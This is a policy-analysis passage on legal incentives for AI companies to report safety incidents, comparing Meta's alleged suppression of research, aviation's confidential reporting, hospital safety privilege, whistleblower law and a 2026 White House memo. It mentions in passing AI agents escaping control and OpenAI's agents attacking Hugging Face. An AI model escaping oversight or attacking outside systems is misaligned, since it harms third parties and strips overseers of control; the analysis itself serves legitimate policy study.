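The allegations against Meta are closer to AI safety because they concern research into harm. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. They said Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021.

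The employees alleged that Meta suggested researchers reduce the risk of such research by involving lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, or by describing findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal." Jason Sattizahn, one of the former researchers, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn alleged that a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

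Meta replied that its critics had put together a few examples to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules could explain why the team had to delete a recording, but they are a weaker reason for omitting an anonymous description of the danger from the findings.

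A court ruling the next month gave some support to the wider allegation. The District of Columbia, which was suing Meta over harm to young users, wanted documents that the company considered privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney–client privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted research findings.

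A judge needs only preliminary evidence to apply this exception, so the ruling doesn't prove that Meta committed fraud. But the ruling makes it riskier for a company to ask its lawyers to edit research. Lawyers can advise on whether a claim is accurate or whether a study breaks privacy law, but a court may order them to hand over advice meant to hide a danger from the public.

Meta may have stopped another study because of its results. In the brief that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that the company abandoned a project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta answered that the method was flawed. Both could be true. Participants knew they had quit and might have expected to feel better, but Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted a reliable answer.

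It is hard to say how much of this came from compulsory disclosure. Haugen leaked her documents, and the bad publicity alone might have made Meta cautious. But the employees' account of using lawyers to shield research only makes sense if someone was thinking about courts.

Chatbot companies face much the same temptation as Meta. They can skip interviewing teenagers about emotional dependence because the product works without that research. Tests of whether a model can write working attack code are harder to skip, because customers want to know how well the model programs and the company needs the results to train it.

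### Confidential reports from pilots

In aviation, regulators dealt with the fear of self-incrimination by protecting people who report mistakes. A crash near Washington in December 1974 killed all 92 people on board after the crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

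The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting program in 1975, but many pilots didn't want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

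NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation if the person files within ten days, didn't act deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years.

The system protects workers' candor, and investigators lose very little because they can still use radar data, recordings and other witnesses. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule even when it waives the penalty, and the system doesn't give airlines immunity from lawsuits by passengers.

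An AI version could let an engineer report a near-miss, such as the alert of June 27, to a neutral body without naming the people involved. But anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of flights resemble one another. Only a few companies run hundreds of agents at once, and an unusual detail such as an improvised message board would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry.

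### Protected safety reviews in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a stronger protection, which covers the institution as well as its staff. Congress passed it in response to two problems. The Institute of Medicine had estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and doctors were reluctant to analyze their mistakes in writing because patients' lawyers might obtain the analysis.

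Under this law, a hospital can send reports about errors to a patient safety organization, which studies them and recommends improvements. The reports and the related analysis are privileged in federal and state proceedings, with a few exceptions, so plaintiffs' lawyers and attorneys general normally can't obtain them.

The protection doesn't cover a patient's medical record, bills or other information that exists separately from the safety review. A family can still obtain the chart, question the nurses under oath and hire an expert to explain what went wrong. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the protection also doesn't cover incident reports that state law requires hospitals to make, even if the hospital sends copies to its safety organization.

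A 2019 report by the health department's inspector general estimated that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. This doesn't prove that the privilege saved lives, because hospitals adopted many other safety measures during the same period.

This is probably the best model for AI incidents. Congress could protect a developer's written analysis of why an agent escaped, while leaving the logs, test results and compulsory incident reports open to investigators. Deciding which documents belong to the analysis would be difficult. Developers would have a reason to classify as much as possible as analysis, and hospitals have fought long court cases over the same question.

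### Whistleblowers in AI companies

Whistleblower laws give companies no protection, but they make concealment riskier because any employee who knows about a suppressed test might tell the government.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

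Large developers must also provide an internal channel where employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and send the reports each quarter to its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused. These quarterly updates create a record that officers and directors knew about a concern. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports, without identifying details.

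These rules address a problem that arose at OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

But SB 53's protection is narrow. It doesn't cover contractors or disclosures to journalists. A researcher who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm might also fall outside it, because harm to individual users doesn't fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it may not cover reports about a dangerous product that breaks no law.

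Whistleblowers also depend on records. Sattizahn and the other Meta employees were persuasive partly because they gave Congress documents. If a company never runs a test, an employee can reveal that decision but can't say what the test would have found.

### The White House's offer to companies that report

In September 2026 the Trump administration opposed shielding AI companies from lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to ensure safety was to hold developers "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

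On November 12, members of the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to an unnamed official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). They argued that the usual standards for starting enforcement might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

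A more limited public statement, described by The Express Tribune, mentioned legal relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and discussed reporting standards for AI developers separately. So it is unclear how far the task force meant to protect a developer whose own model caused the incident.

On December 7 the White House issued a written version of the policy, telling agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo gives agencies 12 months to increase sharing and covers incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost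 cyber threat sharing*).

The memo is addressed to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The table compares the memo with the older protections and with a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat data.

| Protection | Federal regulators | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | The FAA can't normally use a report to punish the person who filed it | FAA rules don't bind them, but NASA removes names | FAA rules don't bind them, but NASA removes names |
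| Patient-safety privilege | Normally can't obtain the protected analysis | Normally can't obtain it | Normally can't obtain it |
| 2015 cyber-threat law | Can't use shared data to regulate a company's lawful activities | Can't use it that way either | Can't sue over the sharing itself |
| December 2026 memo | Must look for ways to ease liability | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Congress could give companies firmer protection because it can override state law. The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 2015* (2015) has sections on protection from liability and preemption. It covers sharing technical information about a threat, but not the damage from the attack, so a company that carelessly lost customers' data could still be sued even if it described the hackers' methods to the government.

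Even that protection is uncertain. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (2026) describes the December memo as a temporary measure in case Congress doesn't renew the 2015 law. News reports differ on whether the law has already lapsed. Stan says its protections ended in January, but *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reports an extension to December 11, which matches the December expiry Reuters reported in November.

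The memo's limits matter to OpenAI because nine states and dozens of families are already suing it. If OpenAI told a federal agency about another break-in by one of its models in return for leniency, Alabama's subpoena would probably require it to hand over the same report, and private plaintiffs could ask for it in discovery. A promise from federal regulators would therefore remove only part of the risk that makes OpenAI's lawyers cautious.

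The offer may also end while the company can still be penalized. The federal government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reports an incident in 2027 would have to trust officials who take office in 2029 to honor it. The FAA's promise to pilots is more dependable because the agency has written it into a regulation and followed it for decades.

The FTC's position is especially unclear. Chairman Ferguson attended the November meeting while the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. If the FTC eases liability for companies that report, it will need to decide whether to include incidents it is already investigating. Leniency for those incidents would do little to encourage new reports, because the agency already knows about them.

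A company whose software commits an attack is also in a different position from the company attacked, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) describes the November advice as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models conduct cyberattacks. The FAA wouldn't waive a pilot's penalty after an accident. A similar limit for AI would reserve leniency for near-misses and escapes that harmed nobody outside the company. In those cases, an early report is most useful and no victim loses a remedy.
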